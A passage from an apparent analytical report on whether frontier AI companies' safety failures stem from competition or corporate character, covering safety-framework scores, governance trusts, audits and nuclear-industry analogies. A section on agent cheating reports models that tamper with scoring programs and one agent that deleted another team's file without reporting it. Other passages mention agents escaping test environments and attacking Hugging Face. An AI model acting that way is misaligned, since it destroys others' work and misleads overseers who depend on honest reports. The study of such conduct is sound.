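| | No rival launch due | Rival launch due next month |
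|---|---|---|
| Dunmore | 8 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Calder | 8 weeks | 7 weeks |

Both companies hurry when a rival is close, so competition clearly has an effect. But Dunmore gives up five weeks of testing and Calder only one, and competition can't explain that difference because both companies face the same pressure. Dunmore's fault is a readiness to give up testing under pressure. Nobody could detect this in quiet months, just as nobody can detect cowardice in a person who is never in danger. Dunmore can therefore be rash even if the race made it cut its testing.

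Comparing real companies is harder. We have to measure the pressure separately from the conduct, since otherwise anyone can excuse a company's bad conduct by saying it must have been under more pressure. A company trying to catch up may have more to gain from haste than the leader. Companies also differ in age, wealth and the laws they work under. Similar conduct doesn't prove that pressure is responsible either, because AI companies hire each other's staff and could have picked up the same vice from one another.

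Practices that barely slow a company down are a better test of its character. Skipping a month of tests may put a company a month ahead, but publishing the results of tests it has already run, or promising not to punish employees who report a breach, delays nothing. When a company does badly on things like these, competition is a weaker excuse.

### What companies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared twelve companies' written safety promises. The researchers work for or with SaferAI, a research organization that studies risk management. They scored each company's safety framework from 0% to 100% on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "may consider". One or two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them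 for consistency.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. The whole industry therefore did badly by the standards of older industries, as we would expect if competition were the cause. But a company that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 54%, so most companies could promise much more without exceeding what a competitor has already promised on any criterion.

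The companies with the lowest scores were Cohere, Naver and Magic, none of which leads the field. If competition at the frontier caused weak safety policies, we might expect companies further back to have stronger ones. But those companies may see less need for strong policies because their models are less dangerous. Conversely, Stelling and colleagues point out that a company further back can make ambitious promises because it is under less pressure to carry them out.

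Two of the criteria come close to measuring character. For risk culture, which includes making risk awareness part of engineers' daily work, Nvidia scored 75%, and Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, scored 50%. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less. For speak-up culture, Anthropic and G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90%, and Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentions a policy on raising concerns but does not include a promise to protect those who use it. Most of the others scored 10% or less. Promising not to retaliate would barely slow a company in the race, so it is hard to blame these gaps on competition.

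SaferAI scored only what each framework contained, and a company can describe a good culture without having one. On a separate criterion, the tone set by a company's leaders, SaferAI gave xAI 50%, partly for stating that it "seriously considers safety and security". SaferAI also discloses that it helped write G42's framework, and it scored Anthropic's policy as it stood before the February 2026 revision.

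The Future of Life Institute's index of July 2026 covers conduct as well as promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June and survey answers from the five companies that responded. The indicators include test results, harmful incidents, lobbying and the treatment of whistleblowers. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how to weight the indicators. The table shows the five companies that appear in both studies, with framework scores from Stelling and colleagues.

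| Company | Framework, overall | Framework, governance | Index, overall (out of 4.3) | Index, governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 2.66 | B |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 2.28 | C |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 1.32 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 2.01 | C- |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0.65 | F |

All five companies compete for much the same customers and researchers, yet their scores differ widely. The two studies rank them in almost the same order, with only Meta and Google DeepMind trading places. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent studies, because one of the index's six areas uses SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence.

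The differences also shrink where caution would hurt a company most. On existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, no company scored above a D+. All four companies that had pledged to pause weakened their pledges. Several frameworks now refer directly to rivals. Google DeepMind's allows it to consider how much risk a launch adds to what competitors have already created, a provision that Stelling and colleagues did not find in the previous version. If each company measures itself against the others, one company's lower standard gives the rest an excuse to lower theirs. This is good evidence that competition affects what companies promise.

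The companies still differed in how they retreated from their commitments. Anthropic explained its change at length. Google DeepMind removed the names of the internal councils that oversee its framework and referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". Between February and August 2025, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it may do so. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI gave a clear justification, according to Stelling and colleagues. Competitive pressure may explain why all three companies loosened their promises, but explaining a change takes little time, so the missing justifications are probably better evidence of the two companies' character than the loosened promises are.

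The index also reports that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. We would expect this if conduct follows pressure, though a conscientious company would also prepare for a new law. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. Meta faced no less competitive pressure than xAI, so something else must explain why they moved in opposite directions.

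Part of the explanation may be that Meta returned the survey, while xAI failed to do so for the first time since the index began. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor safety from poor disclosure, and that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture. The index's purpose could also affect what it measures. The institute hopes to counterbalance the rewards for putting profit first by making companies' safety practices easy to compare. A company that cares about its reputation therefore has a reason to improve whatever the index counts.

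A company's treatment of whistleblowers can differ widely from its policy, and a study that scored only policies would miss the difference. The experts thought the whistleblowing policy Meta described in the survey was reasonable on paper, but they marked the company down because it was actively enforcing an agreement that barred someone from criticizing it. They also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies.

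### Rivals' complaints about xAI

In July 2025, researchers at competing companies publicly criticized xAI, which had just released its Grok 4 model. A few days earlier, the company's chatbot had praised Hitler and made antisemitic comments on the social network X. Boaz Barak of OpenAI called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible". Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless" to launch Grok 4 without documenting any safety tests, and said that other leading companies at least did something to assess safety and publish what they found.

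Barak and Marks both worked for competitors of xAI, as Barak acknowledged, and had an interest in making it look bad. OpenAI had itself released GPT-4.1 that spring without a safety report, and Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks late. But Barak and Marks were well placed to judge how much competition excuses, because their own companies faced it too. If competition had made it impossible to publish safety results, OpenAI and Anthropic could not have published theirs so often.

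The record supports part of the complaint. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without the usual summary of test results, though it had committed to sharing them. They add that the model exceeded the thresholds for hacking ability in xAI's draft framework. The final version, published the following month, left those thresholds out.

Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied in July that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. If so, xAI had already taken the time to test, and it had little to lose by publishing the results unless they were embarrassing. It published a summary in August. As a newcomer trying to catch up, xAI was probably under unusual pressure to launch quickly, but that would explain hurried tests better than unpublished results.

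A year after Grok 4, the experts who graded xAI for the Future of Life Institute found no sign of a meaningful safety team. They also found that nothing in its procedures connected its risk thresholds to launch decisions. If they are right, carelessness is a better description than a single lapse, though outside experts could have missed a team that xAI never described.

### How often AI agents cheat

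In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported on tests of five frontier models for cheating. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked, according to Constantin (2026) in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. This doesn't show that the companies are all alike, since five people who have all told a lie may still differ greatly in honesty. We also need to know how often each model cheats.

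In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives cheating rates for 20 models. The company gave each model 25 scenarios involving ordinary tasks and measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, for instance by tampering with the program that scored its work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and did not report the deletion.

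OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least. These companies sell similar products in the same market, so competition does not force every company to release agents that cheat half the time.

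Models from the same company differ widely, so it is hard to conclude that OpenAI and Anthropic are more careful companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, about an eighth of the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, so Google's best model did better than one of Anthropic's. Neither competition nor Google's character easily explains the gap between the two Google models. It may come from differences in their size, age or training.

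The ranking also depends on which danger is tested. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. A company might be careful about attacks from outside and less careful about its agents' own conduct, much as Doris's honest exam candidate might lie in other situations. The margins of error are also wide, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan says it pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

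A model's conduct is indirect evidence about its maker. Nobody yet knows how to prevent models from cheating, so a careful company may train one that cheats, and a careless company may by luck train one that doesn't. Better evidence about Google would be whether it measured how often Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats before releasing it, and what its managers did about the result.

OpenAI's low rates came only a few months after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Bad publicity may be part of the reason, as it may have been for the decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra. If the rates rose again once the publicity faded, that would mean the low rates had depended on public pressure.

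### Asking the people inside

Researchers have built questionnaires that try to measure an organization's character directly. Muel Kaptein, a Dutch scholar of business ethics, published the Corporate Ethical Virtues scale in 2008. Employees rate 58 statements about their organization, which cover eight qualities:

- clarity about what conduct the organization expects
- the example that supervisors set
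- the example that senior managers set
- feasibility, or whether people have the time, money and information to do what is right
- support, or how far the organization encourages people to identify with its standards
- transparency about what people do and what results from it
- how freely people can discuss ethical problems
- whether the organization rewards good conduct and punishes bad

Kaptein validated the scale in four linked studies. He first used factor analysis to see whether the answers fell into groups, and found eight. He then checked that the same eight fitted further data and were related but distinct. This shows that the questions form consistent groups, but not that they measure ethics. In a later study (2011), Kaptein found that six of the eight qualities were associated with less unethical behaviour in work groups. Researchers in Finland have since found the same eight qualities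 in other organizations.

The scale could help to separate character from competition. If Dunmore's employees gave it low marks for feasibility and high marks for discussion, that would suggest that competition had left the company short of time but that people still spoke up. Low marks for discussion would be harder to blame on rivals, since letting people voice a doubt takes very little time. Dunmore could also repeat the survey in a quiet month and again just before a launch to see which marks fell.

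Surveys like this can detect a fault in a company that none of its employees has in private life. Dunmore's 600 employees are all cautious, for example, but they could truthfully report that nobody raises doubts at launch meetings.

People who fill in Rosa Chun's scale, published in 2005, imagine that a company is a person and rate its personality. Chun first analysed the values that 158 of the world's largest companies described on their websites. She then surveyed 2,548 customers and employees, and used factor analysis to arrive at 24 items in six groups: integrity, empathy, courage, warmth, zeal and conscientiousness. Because customers can answer too, the scale can show whether they rate a company more favourably than its employees do.

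It suits AI companies less well than Kaptein's. Zeal covers qualities such as being innovative, and a reckless AI company might be very innovative. Starting from companies' own websites also favours the virtues that companies like to advertise, and few advertise a willingness to cancel a launch. Customers would also be rating a company without ever seeing its internal tests.

No published study seems to have used either scale on a frontier AI company. The Future of Life Institute surveys the companies rather than their employees, so it learns what a company is willing to say officially. An outside researcher could email employees directly, but those who replied might be mostly the angriest or the most loyal, and some would worry about breaking a confidentiality agreement. Auditors with inside access could reach a more representative sample, but they would still have to persuade employees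 that nobody could trace their answers, which is hardest at companies where people are afraid to speak.

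## Governance and cultural reform as remedies

If some of an AI company's bad conduct comes from its own character, correcting it would require changing the company as well as easing the competition. Collins takes no stand on whether the law should do this with rewards or punishments, but her account suggests where to begin. Owners can alter a company's structure, and managers can rewrite its procedures. Both can also try to influence its ethos, but this is much harder because unwritten norms can't be changed by a vote.

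### The board that dismissed Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The company's structure existed partly to allow such a decision. The board answered to OpenAI's mission rather than to shareholders, and Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to the company, had no seat on it.

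Altman was back within five days. Investors pressed for his return, and Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed it too. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman then gave up their seats.

OpenAI's board could remove a chief executive but could not make employees stay and work for the next one. An AI company is worth very little if all its researchers have left for a rival, so a credible threat to leave can defeat almost any formal power. The threat was probably stronger because employees were about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at roughly $86 billion.

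The episode is weaker evidence against independent boards than it first appears. The directors gave staff almost no reasons for the dismissal, so employees had little basis for siding with the board that weekend against a leader they knew. A law firm's review found in March 2024 that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about the safety of OpenAI's products. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. If she is right, the directors were relying for information on the person they were supposed to oversee. Another board might do better if it had its own sources inside the company and could give staff convincing reasons for its decisions.

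### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, as the nonprofit has been called since the October 2025 restructuring, chooses the company's directors. Under commitments that OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also demand extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The old board rarely had occasion to use this power. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns.

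A committee's power to halt a release is much easier to use than the power to dismiss a chief executive, because halting a release changes one decision and few employees would resign over a delayed model. The power also influences the company's procedures, since teams that expect the committee to ask hard questions have a reason to prepare answers.

The committee's independence is less secure than its powers. When the new structure began, almost all the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they had to judge on one board what they may have approved on the other. Delaware asked that within a year at least two of the Foundation's directors not sit on the company's board. The committee's chair at the time, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, was not on the company's board but could attend its meetings.

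A power to halt releases also does little about dangers that arise before a release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were mostly running on a model that OpenAI had never released. The committee may also review the company's internal safety practices, but only if someone tells it about them. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is the kind of result such a committee should produce, though the concerns came from the company's researchers. The committee's strength will be clearer if it ever stops a release that managers badly want.

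### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to build a stronger version of the same idea. Its *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust serves a purpose that matches the company's own, whereas most trusts serve particular beneficiaries. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect some of the company's directors. The original plan gave them more seats as the company grew, until they could elect a majority.

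Directors chosen by Anthropic's trust became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, as the business ethicist Ewan Kingston points out. But one of the four resigned in May, and his seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. In a tie, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, would normally have had the deciding vote. For several months before the company sold shares to the public, the trust therefore controlled a majority of the board's seats but not of its votes. The trustees could have filled the empty seat at any time.

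Outsiders could not assess the trust properly either. The trustees choose their own successors and get advance notice of certain decisions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But the agreement that governs the trust was not public, so loops could only presume that it let a large majority of shareholders dissolve the trust. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report, made the same complaint about secrecy two weeks later, while Anthropic was trying to attract investors.

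The share offering of November 2026 kept the trust and gave the founders new powers beside it. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) sets out who votes on what:

| Holder | Power | Share in profits |
|---|---|---|
| The trust, with one Class T share | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| The seven founders, with one Class F share | 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the other directors | None from this share |
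| Public investors, with Class A shares | The remaining 49.9%, which the founders also share in through their own Class A stock | Yes |
| Business partners, with Class N shares | Almost none | Yes |
| Employees other than the founders, with Class E shares | Votes on a few limited matters | None from these shares |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, adds that Amazon and Google are among the partners without votes. If most of the founders cannot agree, their special share follows the public vote. The founders' share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven remain in the company that holds it. The trust's share has no expiry date.

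These arrangements protect the trust from an ordinary shareholder revolt, but not necessarily from what happened at OpenAI, where Microsoft also had no vote and still helped reverse the board's decision.

The founders are more likely to cause trouble for the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule it. That gives Anthropic's staff a formal way to do what OpenAI's staff did by threatening to resign. This has some merit, since a trust that had lost the confidence of the founders and nearly all the employees would have little left to govern. But it makes the trust weakest against faults that the founders and employees share. If they all sincerely came to believe that Anthropic had to win the race at any cost, the trustees would be best placed to object, but the founders and employees could outvote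 them.

Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. In late October its members were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. One seat was empty. People with such careers may notice bad incentives that AI researchers have stopped seeing. But they will need someone to tell them when a model is dangerous, a difficulty the old OpenAI board also had.

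### People who can stop a launch

A board meets occasionally, but the staff of an AI company make risky decisions every day. Internal checks act on the procedures staff use to make those decisions. The mildest is internal audit, in which employees examine the company's work and report on it. Silicon Valley Bank had employees doing this. Kroll and colleagues recount that its risk department ran a test showing that rising interest rates would hurt the bank's bonds. The department responded by changing an assumption in its risk model. About two and a half years later, losses on those bonds set off the run that destroyed the bank.

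The bank's test was sound, but nothing compelled anyone to sell the bonds. Kroll and colleagues argue that the freedom to raise a concern matters less than whether the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Otherwise people debate the matter again each time, usually when a deadline is close.

Large internet companies already make such agreements about outages. Their reliability engineers set an "error budget", the amount of failure a service may have in a given period. A service that is meant to work 99.9% of the time can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once outages have used up that time, the team stops adding features until the service is reliable again. Senior managers can often override the rule, but this is deliberately difficult and requires a formal review afterwards. Nobody has to prove that the latest outage was serious, because everyone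 agreed to the limit before they knew whose launch it would delay.

Dunmore could adopt a similar rule. If agents left their test environment twice in one quarter, it would halt all such tests until somebody found the cause. But an error budget accepts some failure, which makes no sense for catastrophes. Internet companies also want their services to work because customers notice failures at once, whereas customers would not notice if Dunmore ignored its limit on escapes.

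After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy created a programme called SUBSAFE to keep hulls watertight. It separates the people who manage a submarine's schedule from those who set the technical standards, so an officer who needs the boat back at sea cannot waive a standard alone. Kroll and colleagues report that in the more than half a century since, the Navy has lost only one submarine that the programme covered, the Scorpion. The Navy had set the check aside in that case, cutting safety work from the submarine's overhaul to return it to service sooner.

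Safety officers need independence from management as well as a title. At Boeing, some employees certified the company's work on behalf of the aviation regulator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that Boeing eventually certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared the consequences of reporting a safety problem. They had the regulator's authority, but Boeing paid them and decided on their promotions.

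Appointing an official critic can fail less visibly. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which telling one group member to play devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic or the others saw it as part of the procedure. A safety lead at an AI company therefore needs access to the evidence and some real power over the launch, as the safety lead had in the experiment with teams of AI agents.

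Protected reporting channels help people who have no authority to stop anything, and they affect a company's norms as well as its procedures. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. These protections encourage pilots to describe near misses that nobody would otherwise hear about.

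A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires the largest AI developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns, and to send those who use it monthly updates on what the company has done about their reports. The monthly update may be the most useful part, because it obliges the company to reply. But the law covers only some employees and only the gravest dangers.

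### Outside auditors

Brundage and colleagues also propose that independent experts, rather than AI companies themselves, assess the companies' safety and security. These auditors would have access to confidential records and publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on. Brundage and colleagues think the audits should cover the whole company, because an accurate assessment of one model can still give a wrong picture of the company. Customers may use the best-behaved model while a riskier one runs internally with broader permissions. The Hugging Face attack, six months after the proposal was published, was a case of this kind.

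They describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents | Gaps between the documents and what people do |
| 2, moderate | Months | Sloppy practice and a selective choice of test results | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample |
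| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

They recommend the first level for all frontier companies and, soon, the second for the most advanced. In January 2026 they thought the third and fourth were not yet feasible. They roughly estimate that the cost would range from $300,000 for a short audit at the first level to several million dollars a year at the top, which is little for a company that spends billions on its models.

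Auditors could first learn much about a company's character at the second level, where they read decision records, interview staff in several departments, and compare what happened with what the policy required. Brundage and colleagues also want them to judge the company's culture, using a five-stage scale from safety engineering. The scale runs from a "pathological" culture, marked by blame and denial, through reactive, bureaucratic and proactive cultures, to a "generative" one, whose members look for hidden faults before they cause accidents.

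Suppose an engineer at Dunmore reports that an agent has reached the internet during a test. If Dunmore is pathological, her manager asks why she was looking. If it is reactive, the company takes an interest only after the agent has attacked somebody. If it is bureaucratic, it files her report correctly. If it is proactive, it also checks its other tests for the same weakness. If it is generative, a colleague has probably found the weakness already, and the managers worry about what else they have overlooked.

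The ladder is useful because it focuses auditors on how people respond to bad news. But a company can be proactive about its products and pathological about criticism of its chief executive, so a single grade could mislead. Brundage and colleagues say they know of no established precedent for assessing the risk culture of AI companies. Auditors would have to develop a method, perhaps starting with questionnaires like Kaptein's, and companies would soon learn which answers the auditors favored.

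Auditors can also lose their independence. In the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $25 million from auditing it and $27 million from advising it. An auditor who reported the fraud would have lost both fees. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at the higher levels, and they suggest a public body to audit the auditors. Audits are a better remedy for carelessness than for dishonesty because, as Brundage and colleagues concede, financial audits have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

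Outside scrutiny has already changed at least one company's procedures. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) identified gaps in how OpenAI monitored its agents, and OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) explains that the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

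The American government has begun to press companies to accept such checks. On 3 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments the companies signed at the White House in September.

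The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are settled. Auditors can begin work without the standards, but their absence makes it easier for a company to arrange a lenient audit. A safety team formed to meet a deadline might likewise consist of people with new job titles and no power to delay anything. Much depends on whether the standards cover internal tests and specify who receives the auditor's findings. Because the commitments are voluntary, it also matters what happens to a company that misses the date.

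### What the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island

David Robinson calls for AI companies to plan as nuclear plants do. The nuclear industry had to learn this kind of care. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, and the reactor partly melted. A similar valve had stuck at another plant 18 months earlier. An engineer at the reactors' manufacturer had written a memo about the danger, but the warning never reached Three Mile Island. A presidential commission concluded that the fundamental problems lay with people and organizations rather than equipment.

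Before the end of the year, the companies that ran American reactors had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Its inspectors, who include staff from other plants, visit each plant about every two years, watch people at work and grade what they see. The institute reports the grades to the plant's owner but does not publish them. At a yearly meeting, the chief executives learn how they compare with one another. The industry's insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The inspections affect procedures directly, and they affect ethos through embarrassment, because executives are compared in front of the peers whose good opinion they most want.

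In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how this worked and how it nearly failed at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. The institute had complained about the plant for years, with little result. In 1987 the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut it after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. Peer pressure worked only after the shutdown, when the institute told the owner's board that its senior managers were to blame and the two most senior soon left.

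American reactors became much more reliable in the following years. Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. Reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and 88% in 2000. It is hard to tell how much the inspections contributed, because the regulator had also tightened its rules, operators were gaining experience, and ownership was changing. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) found no sign that safety got worse at reactors whose owners began selling power in competitive markets, and some signs that it improved. An idle reactor earns nothing, so owners often had a financial reason to keep reactors safe.

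A plant with good grades and good output could still have a serious hidden fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving a liner less than half an inch thick to hold back the pressure. The managers had put production first, and neither the institute nor the regulator had noticed how far standards had slipped.

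The institute responded by describing a healthy safety culture. It now lists ten traits, including a questioning attitude, respectful working relations and an environment in which people feel free to raise concerns. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites to test the idea. Sites with better survey scores tended to do better on several measures of safety in the same year, and on some a year later. This supports the claim that culture and safety go together, but it does not show that publishing a list of traits improves either. The scores may be better simply because staff feel better about a well-run plant.

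As with nuclear companies, a disaster at any AI company could turn the public against all of them, so each has an interest in how the others behave. But American nuclear companies in 1979 mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost nothing by showing a visitor how they worked. An engineer from OpenAI who spent two weeks watching Anthropic's researchers would learn secrets worth billions. Independent auditors avoid some of this problem, but they know less about the work than a peer would.

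Reactors also change slowly, so an inspector could compare the same kind of valve at dozens of plants for decades, while an AI company may replace its main model several times a year. Everyone agreed on what a meltdown was and roughly what led up to one, so they knew which small events counted as warnings. Nobody has a comparable list of warning events for AI. Finally, the nuclear institute was backed by a regulator that could close a plant. Without such a regulator, a company with bad grades could stop attending the meeting.

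### Punishment that reforms

When a company has already committed a crime, a court may be able to compel changes that peers and auditors can only recommend. The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis thinks this should be the only aim of corporate punishment. In *Clockwork Corporations* (2018), he points out that the usual theories call for penalties so severe that prosecutors hesitate to seek them. Suppose a crime earns a company $100 million and prosecutors catch one such crime in twenty. Only a fine of more than $2 billion would make the crime unprofitable on average. A fine that large might bankrupt the company and put thousands of innocent people out of work, so prosecutors often agree to defer the case, and the company is punished too lightly.

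In *Looking Glass*, Diamantis argues that courts should stop fining companies and punish them only by forcing them to reform the organizational traits responsible for their crimes. For example, a court would order ACME, whose reasonable employees polluted a river one small change at a time, to have someone check every finished plan for its effect on the river. ACME's managers could treat a fine as a cost of production. In *Clockwork Corporations*, Diamantis also wants judges to weigh the good parts of a company's character, so that the punishment removes the defect and preserves what the company does well.

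John Hasnas criticizes forced reform as regulation rather than punishment. In reply, Diamantis (2018) suggests that the two of them may be seeing the same thing differently. The label matters to victims, though. A family that lost someone in a crash might feel that a court which improves the company's management without making it suffer has done the company a favor. Diamantis could answer that a conviction condemns the company publicly, that forced reform is unpleasant, and that a fine falls mainly on shareholders, few of whom did anything wrong.

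Matthew Caulfield and William Laufer objected that Diamantis's theory did not take its roots in virtue ethics seriously, and he conceded the point. Collins similarly observes that he treats character as only a tendency to behave in certain ways. A court can more easily change what a company does than what it cares about. That may satisfy someone who judges vices by their effects, but someone who looks to motives will think the company has only learned to behave well while under court supervision.

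The proposal builds on what prosecutors already do. In a short version for NYU Compliance & Enforcement, Diamantis notes that agreements to defer prosecution often require reforms, though imperfectly. For example, Boeing agreed in January 2021 to pay $2.5 billion over the 737 MAX, including a criminal fine of about $244 million, and to strengthen its compliance programme. It had no independent monitor and reported on its own progress. In May 2024 the Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to carry out the programme, which Boeing disputed. Volkswagen, in contrast, had to accept an outside monitor after its emissions fraud. The monitor spent three years examining the company and certified its new compliance programme in 2020, but the certification can't establish whether Volkswagen's engineers would now refuse to cheat.

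The main limit of this remedy for AI companies is that a court can order it only after a crime. Overconfidence is legal, and so is much of what critics call recklessness. The court also has to identify the trait that caused the offence, which would be difficult at a company where several teams each saw part of the danger. If it identified the wrong trait, it might order a new reporting line when the real problem was that nobody was willing to listen to reports.

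### Why nobody can install a safety culture

All these remedies affect ethos only indirectly. Kroll and colleagues warn against treating a safety culture as a component that a company can add, which is a risk of more direct approaches such as training, posters and a statement of values. They draw on the sociologist Susan Silbey, who observed that engineers tend to think of culture as something like an operating system to be installed. On their view, culture consists of norms, meanings and practices that people build up over time, partly through struggles over power. It affects which actions seem possible and legitimate, but people still have to take those actions. For example, a good culture may allow a junior pilot to overrule a captain, but the pilot has to do it, and the airline has to accept the delay.

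Companies often try to instil good character through ethics training with rewards and penalties. Hagendorff (2020), in *AI virtues*, expects most such programmes to fail, because people attend to whatever the programme measures and neglect the rest. People may also treat a penalty as a fee for breaking the rule. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) studied day-care centres in Israel that began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fines ended. A research team that loses 5% of its bonus for skipping a safety review might likewise treat the lost money as the price of skipping it.

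Organizations may also be tempted to use documents for what Kroll and colleagues describe as "symbolic compliance", adopting the appearance of safety without changing their practices. A long safety report can even bury a risk in irrelevant detail. The people who write the report may work hard on it and sincerely believe that it makes the model safer, even though nobody who decides on the launch will change anything because of it.

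If culture grows out of what people do together, reformers can change the conditions under which they do it. They can decide who may stop a launch and make sure that the first person to use this power does not suffer for it. They can keep records that let someone trace a failure to a decision. Kroll and colleagues also recommend the "premortem", in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and explains why. People who are afraid to call a launch dangerous may be willing to explain an imaginary failure. An hour-long premortem at Dunmore might have revealed that all its employees had the same doubts.

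Each of these can become a ritual as well, so what managers do next matters more than the exercise. If Dunmore's team predicts a particular failure and the managers delay the launch to prevent it, employees learn that speaking up works, and the norm of silence weakens a little. Employees learn the opposite if the managers thank everyone and launch on schedule. Because a culture changes through many such occasions, a new chief executive may need years to reform it, even if rewriting the values statement takes only a week.

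Hagendorff cites research which found that people support a policy more readily when it will take effect later. Dunmore's managers might refuse to let a safety lead block next month's launch, but agree to give the lead that power starting next year, when none of them yet knows whose project will be blocked. If next month's model is the dangerous one, though, the reform will come too late for the safety lead to block it.

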